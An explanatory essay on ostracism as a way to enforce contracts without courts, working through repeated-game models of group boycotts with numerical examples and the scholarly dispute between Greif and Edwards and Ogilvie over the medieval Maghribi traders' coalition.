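# Ostracism as a way to enforce contracts without the state, and why it depends on small communities with repeated dealings

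## Keeping promises without courts

Economists and legal scholars use "ostracism" to mean a whole group's refusal to deal with a member who has cheated, while the other members keep dealing with one another. It is one way people can enforce contracts when no court or police force will. Researchers have reported it, or something close to it, among medieval merchants, diamond dealers, cattle ranchers and villagers. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an explanation of why the threat works and when it should fail.

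A sale on credit shows why promises may need enforcing. A rancher gives a butcher an ox, and the butcher promises to pay in thirty days. Once he has the ox, paying for it will bring him nothing more. If the nearest court is far away or corrupt, or if suing would cost more than the ox is worth, the rancher has to rely on the butcher's promise.

A Sicilian rancher described selling animals to a butcher in an interview with the sociologist Diego Gambetta, which the economist Avinash Dixit (2009) quotes in a lecture on economic governance. The butcher knows that the rancher wants to pass off a poor animal, since an ox can be sicker than it looks, and the rancher knows that the butcher wants to avoid paying. Both therefore pay a commission to a mafioso called Peppe, who makes them keep to the deal.

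In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever performs their side of an agreement first has no assurance that the other will perform afterwards, because "the bonds of words are too weak to bridle mens ambition". He concluded that any reasonable suspicion makes such an agreement void unless a common power has both the right and the force to make the two sides keep it.

The difficulty extends beyond cattle. In *The fundamental problem of exchange*, the economic historian Avner Greif (2000) argues that exchange is always sequential, because some time passes between one side's performance and the other's. A lender parts with money before the borrower repays, and a worker may work before the employer pays the wage. Unless the side that performs later can commit in advance to doing so, nobody will go first, even when both would gain. Greif adds that a borrower often knows better than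 the lender whether a venture is sound. But a borrower with a hopeless venture would praise it just as warmly, so the lender learns little from the praise and some sound ventures go without a loan.

### A single trade

In a made-up example, two people, A and B, each own something worth 2 to its owner and 3 to the other. If both hand their goods over, each gains 3 − 2 = 1. If one takes the other's goods and hands over nothing, the cheat gains 3 and the victim loses 2. If neither hands anything over, both gain 0.

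| | B is honest | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A is honest** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A loses 2, B gets 3 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 3, B loses 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of situation a prisoner's dilemma. If B is honest, A gets 3 by cheating and 1 by dealing honestly. If B cheats, A gets 0 by cheating and loses 2 by dealing honestly. So A does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cheat and get 0, when they could have had 1 each. In a single meeting, this is the only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no one gains by changing only their own. The one-time gain from cheating an honest partner, here 3 − 1 = 2, is the temptation, written g.

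The table assumes that both sides act at once. When A has to go first, as the rancher did, the trade usually fails before any goods change hands. Once A has delivered, B gets 1 for keeping the promise and 3 for breaking it, so B breaks it. A can foresee this and keeps the goods. Greif calls this version a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. A place with no means of enforcement may therefore have few frauds, because nobody there risks enough for anyone to steal.

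### The same trade, over and over

Now suppose A and B expect to meet again every month. What they do today can affect what they get later, and how much that matters depends on how much they care about later. Economists measure this with the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's worth of one unit received next period. With δ = 0.9, a gain of 1 is worth 0.9 now if it comes next period and 0.81 if it comes two periods from now. The discount factor can be below 1 because people are impatient or, as Panther (1998) points out in *Non-Legal Sanctions*, because the relationship may end for some outside reason. A perfectly patient person whose partner has a one-in-ten chance each period of dying or moving away should use a δ of 0.9.

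Suppose A and B deal honestly with each other until one of them cheats, and never deal honestly with each other again after that. This is two-party enforcement, because only the victim punishes the cheater. Whether it keeps A honest depends on how A's gain from cheating today compares with A's losses from tomorrow on.

The gain is g. The loss is one honest trade in every later period, and if an honest trade is worth 1, the total in today's terms is δ + δ² + δ³ and so on without end. Call this sum S. Multiplying S by δ gives the same series without its first term, so S − δS = δ, and S = δ/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore holds if

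g ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × the value of one honest trade.

With δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which exceeds the temptation of 2. A trader who cheats gets 3 today and nothing afterwards, while an honest trader gets 1 today and future trade worth 9. In this trade, the rule would still work with much less patience, down to δ = 2/3, where the two sides of the condition are equal. At δ = 0.5 the future is worth only 1, so A cheats.

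The threat is also credible in the sense that B has no reason to relent alone. If B expects A to cheat from now on, B's best reply is to cheat as well. Both would gain by making up, however, which is a standard worry about punishments of this kind. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, gives the condition in a general form that goes back to James Friedman in 1971.

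The argument that repeated dealings keep people honest depends partly on nobody knowing which meeting will be the last. In a known last meeting, neither side has future dealings to lose, so both cheat. In the meeting before it, both expect cheating next time whatever they do, so they cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first meeting. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) explains this unravelling and describes a way to avoid it. If exclusion from a group hurts more than staying in it among cheats, the threat of exclusion can keep people honest until the final round.

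The other assumption is that A and B trade with each other in every period, so the figure of 9 is the value of one steady relationship. If they traded only once in several years, each would have far less to lose, and a victim who stopped dealing with the other would barely hurt him.

The general result about what repetition can achieve is called the folk theorem, because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published a proof. If the players are patient enough and everyone sees everything the others do, then, with minor exceptions, any average payoffs the game can produce are possible in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit that player to. Honest trade for ever meets this condition, but so do many worse arrangements. In the invented trade, cheating for ever is an equilibrium at any discount factor. Two very patient people could also settle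 into a pattern in which A cheats in almost a third of their trades and B puts up with it, since B still does slightly better than with no trade at all. Panther notes that no generally accepted theory predicts which equilibrium people will reach, though he finds some intuitive appeal in the idea that they eventually reach a good one.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen show that ostracism can sustain inefficient arrangements as well as efficient ones. A guild, for example, could expel members not only for fraud but also for charging too little. So a community's ability to enforce its rules is not evidence that the rules are good.

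### What counts as ostracism

The word "ostracism" comes from the Greek for the broken shards on which citizens of ancient Athens wrote their votes to expel people they thought a threat to the state. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen use it more generally to mean a social group's refusal to deal with people it disapproves of.

Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, describe a community of three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, each of whom has a partnership with the other two. Suppose Ann cheats Bob. If only Bob stops dealing with her, that is two-party enforcement, and Ann keeps half her business. If Carol also stops dealing with Ann, while Carol and Bob go on trading honestly with each other, that is ostracism. It is a form of group enforcement because Carol punishes Ann despite having lost nothing from the cheating.

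Group enforcement can also take a cruder form, contagion, in which a person who meets a cheat stops cooperating with everyone, innocent or not. Bob loses his goods to Ann, and when he next meets Carol, he cheats her. Carol then starts cheating too, and before long Ann has no honest partner left. Theorists studied contagion because it needs almost no information. Wolitzky describes models in which it keeps people honest even though they cannot recognise one another. However, it makes Carol suffer for something Ann did, and a single mistake can set it off. Ostracism spares Carol, but she has to learn that Ann cheated. Dixit likewise points out that any punishment aimed at a particular person requires knowing who cheated, not only that someone did.

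Peppe sells violence. Panther places ostracism on a scale of sanctions that runs from expressions of disapproval to physical force, and it falls well short of force. Bob and Carol take nothing that belongs to Ann. She loses only the gains from future trades, which they were always free to decline. Panther argues more generally that a group can punish someone without violating their legal rights only because part of what people value, such as their neighbours' custom and goodwill, is not theirs by right. This is why a trade association inside a modern state can often ostracise a member lawfully, while Peppe's methods would be a crime.

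Guilt can make people keep their promises even when nobody else would punish them for cheating. If Ann would feel worse about cheating than the extra 2 is worth to her, she will deal honestly with a stranger she will never see again, whether or not the condition on δ holds. Dixit counts such feelings among the real supports of trade and notes the effort that families, schools and religious bodies put into instilling them in children. Guilt also makes field evidence hard to interpret. When villagers keep their promises, the cause could be guilt, fear of losing one partner or fear of losing all of them, and the three look much the same from outside.

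### Why the size of the community might matter

The thesis is that ostracism can enforce contracts without the state, but works dependably only in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, hear quickly about a cheat and would lose a lot by leaving. Its main proponents are Greif, who studied a network of medieval traders; Dixit, who modelled honesty among near and distant neighbours in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement* (2003); and the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, who studied how ranchers in Shasta County, California, settle disputes over stray cattle.

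In his 2009 lecture, Dixit says that private enforcement of this kind relies on good communication and the threat of expulsion, and that it can make contracts credible "only in the small group". Ellickson instead claims that close-knit groups tend to develop efficient norms, according to *The Irrelevance of Law*, Reason's review of his book. He calls a group close-knit when informal power is widely spread among its members and news about conduct circulates easily, so a large group could in principle qualify and a small one might not.

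The mathematics so far gives some support to Ellickson's wording. Wolitzky observes that when everyone sees everything, the condition for honesty doesn't depend on the number of people, so a thousand traders need no more patience than two. If size matters, it must be through something that tends to change as a group grows. The obvious candidate is what members know about each other, since nobody in a town of fifty thousand sees everything. How often the same people meet and how easily a cheat can start again elsewhere are likely to change as well. Wolitzky also discusses eBay, which seems to count against the thesis. Buyers and sellers there live thousands of miles apart and often deal only once, but they still have reason to behave because a bad rating can drive away a seller's later customers.

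Greif (2025), in *Commitment, Coercion, and Markets*, argues that the institutions that enforce contracts determine in which transactions people can commit to keeping their word. If a community has only ostracism to enforce contracts, and it works only among insiders, profitable deals with outsiders go undone. Dixit calls this the most serious drawback of ostracism, and says that it breaks up markets for capital and even for labour.

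The thesis is hard to test on historical cases. In his 2000 article, Greif compares institutions that enforce contracts to armies in peacetime, which people judge by how little they have to use them. The archives will contain no expulsions if the threat of expulsion worked perfectly, or if nobody ever made it. Historians therefore have to look for other evidence, such as letters in which merchants warn each other about a cheat or explain why they are afraid to become one.

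## How exclusion by a whole group strengthens a promise

Losing a partner cost 9 in the invented trade because the two people met every month and did all their business with each other. Most traders spread their business over many partners. Suppose Ann has ten and trades with one of them, picked at random, each month. Her future trade is still worth 9 today, but Bob accounts for only a tenth of it, or 0.9.

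When Ann next meets Bob, she can gain 2 by cheating him. If Bob alone stops dealing with her afterwards, she gives up 0.9 and comes out ahead, so she cheats. If all ten partners stop, she gives up 9, so she deals honestly.

| Ann's partners | Her loss if only the victim stops dealing with her | Her loss if every partner stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
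| 100 | 0.09 | 9 |

Under two-party enforcement, Ann loses 9/k by cheating if she has k partners. This exceeds a temptation of 2 when she has four partners, but not when she has five or more. Greater patience could make up for this, but with ten partners she would need a discount factor of about 0.95. If all ten would boycott her, a discount factor of 2/3 is enough, as it was with one partner.

The last column stays at 9 however many partners Ann has, so group size doesn't matter in Wolitzky's condition for honesty when everyone sees everything. But this requires every partner to hear about Bob before meeting Ann, and everyone to follow the same rule. Wolitzky mentions the worry that nobody tells thousands of people which equilibrium to play, which Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the "missing choreographer". He knows of no research on whether coordinating on an equilibrium gets harder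 in repeated games as the group grows.

### When ten threats are no better than one

Combining threats does not always make them stronger. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) examined a similar idea about firms that keep prices high by threatening each other with a price war. If the firms and the markets are identical and unit costs are constant, meeting in many markets makes no difference. A firm that meets the same rival in ten markets and expects punishment in all of them would cheat in all ten at once, so it has ten times as much to gain from cheating as well as ten times as much to lose.

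Group exclusion also fails to strengthen Ann's promise if she trades with all ten partners at the same moment every month. Let δ be 0.5, so that each relationship has a future worth 1. One partner's threat to leave is then too weak to deter her from cheating for a gain of 2. If all ten threaten to leave when she cheats any of them, she stands to lose 10, but she can cheat all ten at once and gain 20. Pooling multiplies both her gain and her loss by ten, so she still gains more than she loses.

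The ten-partner boycott avoids this because Ann meets her partners one at a time. If she cheats Bob out of 2, Carol will know by the time Ann meets her. Ann therefore risks all her future trade for the proceeds of a single fraud. If she could cheat all ten before they heard about it, most of the advantage would disappear.

Pooling can also help when trades happen at the same time, if some are more tempting to cheat on than others. Suppose δ is 0.9 again and Ann deals with both Bob and Carol every month, so that each relationship is worth 9. Ann would gain 2 by cheating Bob, as before, but 12 by stealing jewels that Carol entrusts to her. If only Carol punishes the theft, Ann steals the jewels. If Bob and Carol both leave after a fraud on either, Ann can gain at most 14, by cheating both, and she would lose 18. Bob's trade is worth 7 more than Ann could gain by cheating him, which is enough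 to make up for the 3 by which the jewels exceed the value of Carol's trade.

*Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* adds an exception for firms that value each extra unit of profit less than the one before. For these firms, contact in several markets always makes collusion easier, and can make it possible in all of them when it would otherwise be possible in none. Poor traders may well value profit this way. For someone who lives on what she earns from trade, losing all ten partners is more than ten times as bad as losing one, and the tenth fraud in a single morning adds less to her welfare than the first.

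### Why anyone would join the boycott

Bob has an obvious reason to avoid Ann, who cheated him. Carol has lost nothing, and an honest trade with Ann would bring her 1. In the invented trade she may still refuse because she expects Ann to cheat again, which is also why Bob has no reason to relent alone. Greif's medieval merchants had a more practical reason to refuse, since an agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again.

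A group that works together faces a harder choice, because it may need the person it expels. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen open their paper with a parable about a tribe in which each hunter brings home more meat when more people hunt. Custom obliges the hunters to share with those who stay behind to fish, so everyone stays behind. The elders then decree that anyone who avoids the hunt must leave the tribe. Uurguu, a strong man, avoids it. He points out that he has as much reason as the others to hunt tomorrow and that they will all eat less without him, but they expel him at once.

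A made-up example shows what the tribe gives up. The tribe has four members, Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. If m of its n members hunt, each member receives meat worth 3m²/n, whether or not they hunted. Each hunter loses 8 from the effort of hunting, and an outcast loses 9 for each round in exile.

| | Each hunter gets | The slacker or outcast gets |
|---|---|---|
| All four hunt | 4 | – |
| Three hunt, Dan stays behind | −1.25 | 6.75 |
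| Three hunt, Dan is in exile | 1 | −9 |
| Nobody hunts | – | 0 |

Dan gets 6.75 by staying behind, instead of the 4 he would get by hunting. Whether the others want him gone depends on what he will do next. Expelling him leaves each hunter with 1, which is better than the −1.25 each would get if he kept slacking but worse than the 4 each would get if, like Uurguu, he hunted from then on.

In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2012) studied groups in which free-riders do not reform. Contributors each pay an amount c into a pool, which grows by a factor r and is divided equally among the n members of the group. Some contributors also pay to shut free-riders out of the division. People imitate successful strategies. If shutting someone out always succeeds and costs less than (r − 1)c/(n − 1), excluders can take over a population of almost all free-riders,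 because a lone excluder who shuts out the other n − 1 members keeps the whole return on her own contribution and earns more than they do.

With c = 1 and r = 3, the limit on the cost of excluding each free-rider is 0.5 in a group of five and about 0.22 in a group of ten, so exclusion has to be cheaper in larger groups. Spotting free-riders must also cost little or nothing. If excluders have to pay to keep watch, people who contribute but leave monitoring and exclusion to others do better than the excluders, and full cooperation is no longer stable.

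Traders who boycott a cheat have no pool to divide, so when Carol turns Ann away, she gains no extra share and makes one trade fewer. If Ann would have dealt honestly with her, Carol loses what she would have gained from the trade, just as the hunters lose by expelling Dan if he has reformed.

### Expelling those who fail to expel

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen propose that the group punish members who don't punish others. Each round of their model has two phases. In the first, any member can expel any other with a single vote. In the second, the remaining members decide whether to work or slack, then share the output equally. An expelled member misses that round's work and the next vote, then returns unless someone votes to expel him again.

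Under a strategy called Banishment, a member works in every round except the last. He votes to expel everyone who broke the strategy in the latest work or voting phase, and no one else. A member breaks the strategy by slacking, by voting against an innocent member, or by sparing someone who deserved expulsion. A member who spares a slacker therefore becomes a target herself, as does anyone who then spares her.

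Suppose Dan has slacked, and Carol would like to keep him because he hunts well. She can't save him, since Ann's vote or Bob's is enough to expel him. If she spares him, the others will expel her in the next round, when she will lose 9 instead of gaining 4. That difference of 13 is worth 11.7 today. Since she will be expelled anyway, she might as well slack in today's hunt, which gives her 4 instead of 1. That gain of 3 is much smaller than the 11.7 she loses, so she votes against Dan. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen explain that the whole group shares the benefit of keeping an offender, but only the person who spares him is penalized.

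The strategy also works when everyone knows which round is last, whereas two people who can threaten only each other would stop cooperating. Nobody hunts in the final round, because no punishment can follow. Three idle members do no worse than four, so the others lose nothing by expelling someone then, and their threat to do so is believable in the round before. A member who slacks in that earlier round gains 2.75 but then loses 9 by spending the final round in exile, a loss worth 8.1 at the time of slacking. So everyone hunts in the last round but one. Members can also punish one another in that round for failing to vote, which makes the threat believable a round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each round back to the first.

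In the invented trade, exclusion hurts no more than staying among cheats, because both leave a trader with 0. A purely commercial boycott would therefore unravel if traders knew when trading would end. It might hold if membership also brought something besides trade, such as company or help in illness. Those benefits would have to be worth at least about 2.2 a month, since a trader who cheats in the second-to-last month gains 2 and would lose the benefits a month later.

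If nobody knows when the hunting will end, a threat by the whole group to give up hunting for good deters a slacker only if δ is above about 0.41. The threat of one round of exile deters a slacker even when δ is as low as about 0.21, and most of the loss falls on the offender.

The weak point is the last vote, when members neither gain nor lose by expelling an offender. They may not bother to vote, and they wouldn't if voting were even slightly burdensome. A group in which nobody hunts and nobody votes is also in equilibrium. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen solve both problems by adding "a little morality", a slight pleasure in expelling wrongdoers, which makes Banishment's outcome the only one possible and can also outweigh a small burden of voting. Kindness would do harm here, because altruists don't want to punish anyone. Members also have to see how each of them voted, which is easier around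 a campfire than in a trade where the outcast can do business in private.

### The temptation to forgive

Under Banishment, no single member gains by sparing Dan, but all four would gain by agreeing to spare him and not to punish anyone for it. Each would then get 4 this round, whereas if they expel him, the others get 1 and Dan gets −9. If Dan expects to be spared, he has no reason to hunt. In 1994, Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast raised a similar problem with the embargoes that medieval merchant guilds threatened against cities whose rulers failed to protect merchants' property. An individual merchant could gain by trading with an embargoed city.

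Game theorists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if there is never a point, even after someone has cheated, when all the players would rather switch to another arrangement that would itself hold. The boycott by Ann's ten partners may not meet this standard. Once she has cheated Bob, the other nine could give her one last chance and threaten to shun her if she cheats again. Those nine relationships are worth 8.1 to her, so she would keep her word, and they would keep her business. But if everyone expects her to get a last chance, Ann loses only 0.9 by cheating Bob.

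Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, looked for networks in which giving someone a last chance would be worthless. They modelled people who do each other favours but meet too seldom for any two to rely on each other without pressure from others. In their model, a relationship that breaks down never resumes. The networks that meet their condition consist of small groups in which everyone deals with everyone else.

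The invented trade shows why small groups have the advantage. Suppose four people each trade with the other three, and each pair meets on average one month in ten, so that a relationship is again worth 0.9. Ann's three relationships are together worth 2.7, more than the temptation. If she cheats Bob and loses him, her other two are worth only 1.8, too little to keep her honest with Carol or Dan. Carol and Dan know this and have nothing to gain by forgiving her, so self-interest is enough to make them drop her too.

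The punishment hurts even the members who did nothing wrong. Without Ann, each of them has only two partners left in the group, also worth 1.8, so they can no longer rely on one another. This makes the punishment closer to contagion than to ostracism, but it harms only the four people in the group. If Carol also belongs to another group of four, that group continues because it never depended on Ann.

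Jackson and colleagues call a network of such groups, joined in a tree-like pattern, a social quilt. They show more generally that in networks that survive both renegotiation and the spread of damage, any two people who exchange favours must have a friend in common. In data on favour exchange in 75 villages in rural India, they found that many of the pairs did. The theory predicts this pattern, but people often meet their friends through other friends, which would also produce it. A common friend may also matter mainly because he passes on news.

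Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, argue that forgiveness need not weaken a large group at all. They say earlier work found otherwise partly because it assumed that people who resume dealing with a cheat do so on equal terms. In their scheme, everyone can see what everyone does. At her next meeting, a cheat does her part and receives nothing in return, while the others go on trading as usual. After that, they treat her as they did before.

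Under this scheme, if Ann cheats Bob in the invented trade, she must then give her goods to the next person she meets for nothing. She loses 2 where an honest trade would have brought her 1. Discounted by a month, that difference of 3 is worth 2.7 when she decides whether to cheat Bob, which is more than the 2 she would gain. If she refuses to do penance, she saves 2 now but faces the same demand next month, so the same calculation leads her to go through with it. The person she meets gets 3 instead of 1 and so has no reason to let her off. The scheme works down to a discount factor of 2/3, the same limit as for a lifelong boycott.

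Penance also deals with Carol's reluctance to punish Ann for cheating Bob, because Carol now profits from punishing her. Under penance, unlike ostracism, the community keeps dealing with the cheat. But penance works only if the cheat comes back to do it, and a trader who has left town with the goods won't.

Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, study rules that deter groups of people from breaking them together. Such rules can work when everyone sees what everyone does, but secret side payments can weaken them. For instance, Ann might secretly pay Carol to keep dealing with her.

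A punishment can also weaken if the group keeps meeting to review it. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, model insiders who repeatedly renegotiate how everyone should behave, including outsiders who have no part in the talks. The insiders cannot commit to punishing an outsider beyond their next negotiation, because they would then abandon the punishment. A merchant council that reconsidered every boycott at its monthly meeting would have this problem with a foreign trader who had no seat on it.

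Ali and colleagues also consider a community in which people see only their own dealings, and any two of them can secretly agree to resume cooperation. The chance to renegotiate reduces this community's gains compared with ordinary contagion, but the share lost shrinks towards zero as the community grows. If large groups do find it harder to punish cheats, their members' readiness to forgive is probably not the main reason.

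## The Maghribi traders and the dispute over their coalition

Economists who argue that merchants can manage without courts often cite the Maghribi traders, whom Greif studied. The World Bank opened its 2002 *World Development Report* with them, as the Cambridge economists Edwards and Ogilvie note in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008). They were Jewish merchants whose families came from the Maghreb, the Muslim lands west of Egypt, and in the eleventh century they traded across the Mediterranean from Spain to Constantinople. Edwards and Ogilvie deny that these traders had the coalition they are famous for.

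Nearly everything historians know about the Maghribis comes from one synagogue storeroom, or geniza, in Fustat (Old Cairo). Jewish custom forbids throwing away writing that may contain God's name, so the synagogue kept old papers there. Worshippers also left business letters, accounts and court papers, mostly in Arabic written in Hebrew script. The historian Moshe Gil has published 818 documents from the Cairo Geniza that concern traders of the period, mostly letters between merchants and agents. Nobody deposited papers systematically, so no trader's correspondence is complete.

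A merchant in Fustat who wanted to sell pepper in Palermo could sail there with it or send it to an agent who lived there. The agent would unload the ship, pay the customs and the bribes, store the pepper and decide when, to whom and at what price to sell it. Using an agent saved the merchant a long and dangerous voyage. But the agent could disappear with the goods, neglect them, or report a lower price than he got and pocket the difference, and the merchant, a thousand miles away, couldn't see the price of pepper in Palermo.

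Greif argued in 1989 that the Maghribi traders deterred cheating by their agents by forming what he called a coalition. Members hired one another as agents, and an agent who cheated one member could expect no work from the rest. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif 1993) added a formal model to explain why a merchant would refuse to hire someone who had cheated another merchant.

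### What an honest agent costs

To illustrate the model, suppose the merchant's pepper is worth 2 to him at home and an agent in Palermo could sell it for 4. If the agent's wage is 1, each side gains 1. If the agent steals the pepper, he gets only 3, because stolen goods sell badly, and the merchant loses 2. These payoffs are the same as in the invented trade, except that only the agent can cheat. The merchant will pay a wage of up to 2, since above that he does better by selling at home.

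In Greif's model there are more agents than merchants. Each month a merchant offers an agent a wage, the agent either does the work or steals the goods, and the merchant then keeps him or looks for another. Some relationships also end through no one's fault, for example when a merchant goes bankrupt or a trade route shifts. An agent who is out of work waits for another merchant to hire him. For simplicity, we assume here that he earns nothing while he waits.

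The wage must make staying honest worth at least the 3 that the agent could steal. Suppose only one merchant will ever hire a known cheat again. If the job has a one-in-ten chance of ending each month and δ is 0.9, next month's wage is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of this month's. At a wage of W, the job is worth W/(1 − 0.81) = W/0.19, which reaches 3 when W is 0.57.

An agent with a clean name needs less, because he can expect other work when this job ends. If he could always find a new merchant without missing a month, his career would be worth W/0.1, and a wage of 0.30 would keep him honest. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, gives a general formula for the lowest wage that works. With no pay between jobs it becomes

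W = α × [1 − δ(1 − τ) − δτh/(1 − δ(1 − h))].

Here α is the amount the agent can steal, τ is the monthly chance that the job ends through nobody's fault, and h is the monthly chance that an unemployed agent gets hired. With α = 3 and δ = 0.9, the wages are as follows.

| Chance of being hired each month when out of work | Lowest wage if one job in ten ends each month | Lowest wage if half of all jobs end each month |
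|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0 (a known cheat) | 0.57 | 1.65 |

A merchant who hires a known cheat therefore has to pay him more than other agents to keep him honest. The cheat has less to lose, because other merchants will avoid him too. This gives a merchant reason to avoid the cheat even if he feels no loyalty to the victim and thinks the cheat's character is no worse than other agents'. The difference in wages grows when jobs end often, and it vanishes if they never end, since an agent who never needs another job doesn't care whether anyone else would hire him.

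The argument is circular, as Greif recognises. If merchants expect a cheat to find work as easily as anyone else, he needs no higher wage and nobody has a reason to refuse him. Greif calls this the individualistic belief, and the expectation of a general boycott the collectivist belief. Either can sustain itself, but they lead to very different wages. In the example, an unemployed agent has an even chance of finding work each month, and one job in ten ends each month. Merchants who expect no boycott then have to pay about 1.8 instead of 0.32, because a thief will soon have another job. If half of all jobs ended each month, they would have to pay about 2.3, which is more than the trade is worth to them, so they would keep the pepper in Fustat.

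Harbord found a gap in this reasoning. It explains why other merchants avoid a cheat, but not why the victim should dismiss him. If nobody else knows about the theft, the victim gains nothing by hiring another agent, who would need the same wage. If changing agents costs anything, the victim keeps the cheat. Agents can foresee this, so they steal, and the arrangement collapses. The reasoning holds only if changing agents is free or if every merchant sees what every agent does, and Harbord doubts that either was true of the Maghribis.

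His solution is compensation, which Greif had reported that the traders used in practice. The cheat keeps his job but pays the merchant at least as much as he gained by cheating. He is willing to pay because he would lose more by being shunned for ever. Ostracism then serves only as a threat to make him pay, as lasting exclusion would for a cheat who refused the penance that Ali and colleagues describe. Compensation also works better than permanent exclusion if merchants sometimes wrongly conclude that an agent has cheated, because permanent exclusion eventually leaves too few agents with a clean reputation, and trade breaks down.

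### Five quarrels

The model shows that a boycott could have sustained itself, but whether the Maghribis had one has to be judged from the letters. Greif relied on five quarrels as direct evidence of a coalition, and Edwards and Ogilvie reread all five. They point out that a trader who worries about his reputation may fear losing only the partner he is writing to. Evidence of a coalition has to show that people the accused had never cheated turned against him.

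The most detailed case is that of Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi's money. In a letter of 1055 to the trader Hayyim, Abun complained that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters and that people threw the accusation at him whatever the topic. Greif concluded that merchants as far away as Sicily had broken off relations with Abun. Edwards and Ogilvie found that, according to the letter, the rumour had reached only Jerusalem, Alexandria and Fustat, all within about 315 miles. They added that Abun's accusers had gone to court and that the victim may not have been a trader. They also noted that within four years Abun was again doing business with Nahray ben Nissim, a leading merchant in Fustat who had stopped answering him.

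Part of the dispute is about translation. Abun cursed the man who had passed the story on to Hayyim after only hearing it in the "court" of the head of the Jewish academy. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that the original word is *majlis*, which could mean any hall where people gathered. The two sides also differ over why Nahray kept silent. In the translation that Edwards and Ogilvie use, he didn't want to risk Abun's censure. In Greif's, he didn't want to risk "the public exposure of an answer", which would mean he feared what other traders would think of him for writing to Abun. If Greif is right, Nahray's silence is the best evidence in the dispute, because it shows pressure on a man whom Abun had not cheated.

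Greif also cites a later letter in which Abun wrote that nobody in those lands would go into partnership with him. Jessica Goldberg, a historian who studied the merchants' letters in a 2005 dissertation, concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping or extending his network. Greif's claim that Abun had to compensate his victim before business resumed has less support. Edwards and Ogilvie found no mention of compensation in any of Abun's seven surviving letters. That also weakens the historical basis of Harbord's model, since Harbord took the practice of compensation from Greif.

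People clearly did withhold money from Yahya ben Musa, a Tunisian trader. Around 1040 he wrote that the public had turned hostile and that those who owed money to his late father were conspiring to keep it from him. Edwards and Ogilvie stress that the trouble began when a power of attorney against him arrived from Egypt and ended when a judge took his side. Greif answers that the accuser, a merchant in Fustat, had already appealed to the court several times without result and was now threatening to make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west". He adds that Yahya's name later appears on a list of people who received charity. The letter fits both readings, since a legal document started the affair but no court had ordered the debtors to withhold payment.

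The other three cases are weaker. Samhun ben Da'ud, in Tunisia, complained that his creditors' letters from Fustat had reached "everyone" and were ruining his honour. This shows that bad news travelled between the Maghribis' two main centres, but not that anyone stopped dealing with him. Maymun ben Khalfa, writing from Palermo, told Nahray that Nahray's quarrel with an agent there worried everyone. Greif takes this as fear that they would all have to offer the agent costlier terms once he had a bad name, as in the model. Edwards and Ogilvie think the agent was the merchants' local representative, so any doubt about him would trouble his clients.

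In the fifth case, Khalluf ben Musa, also in Palermo, sold a partner's pepper cheaply and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain with the partner, although the law didn't require it and he planned to do less business with him. Greif says that Khalluf was protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie say that he wanted to part smoothly from a difficult man. Khalluf wrote that he expected no gratitude, which doesn't settle the matter.

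The letters therefore contain at least two cases, Abun's and Yahya's, in which people the accused had not cheated acted against him, but none in which the whole community did. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that the traders sometimes used "a form of collective punishment", and compare it to the gossip that hurt unreliable suppliers among American businessmen in the 1950s and 1960s. Greif replies that a boycott by everyone is part of his simplified model, and that his historical claim is only that enough people besides the victim responded to make cheating unprofitable.

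That weaker claim is enough for the theory, because a boycott needn't be complete to work. If Ann has ten partners and each is worth 0.9 to her, she will stay honest as long as she expects Bob and any two others to drop her, since she would then lose 2.7 to gain 2. But the weaker claim is harder to refute, and it makes the Maghribis look more like other merchants than Greif's early papers suggested.

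Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news travelled fast or accurately enough for any boycott to work. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died, and the letters contain many angry denials of rumours. According to Greif, a merchant only needs to be able to find out about an agent before hiring him, and the main trading centres corresponded regularly. Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, points out that slow news would hamper courts at least as much, because a judge in Fustat could learn what had happened in Palermo no more easily than a merchant could.

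### How much the courts did

In 2008, Edwards and Ogilvie argued that the Maghribis enforced their contracts mainly through the legal system. The traders could go to Jewish courts, to Muslim courts and even to the sultan. They registered partnerships, certified letters and appointed representatives to collect debts. Edwards and Ogilvie also cited Gil's opinion that Jewish courts kept trade relations in order.

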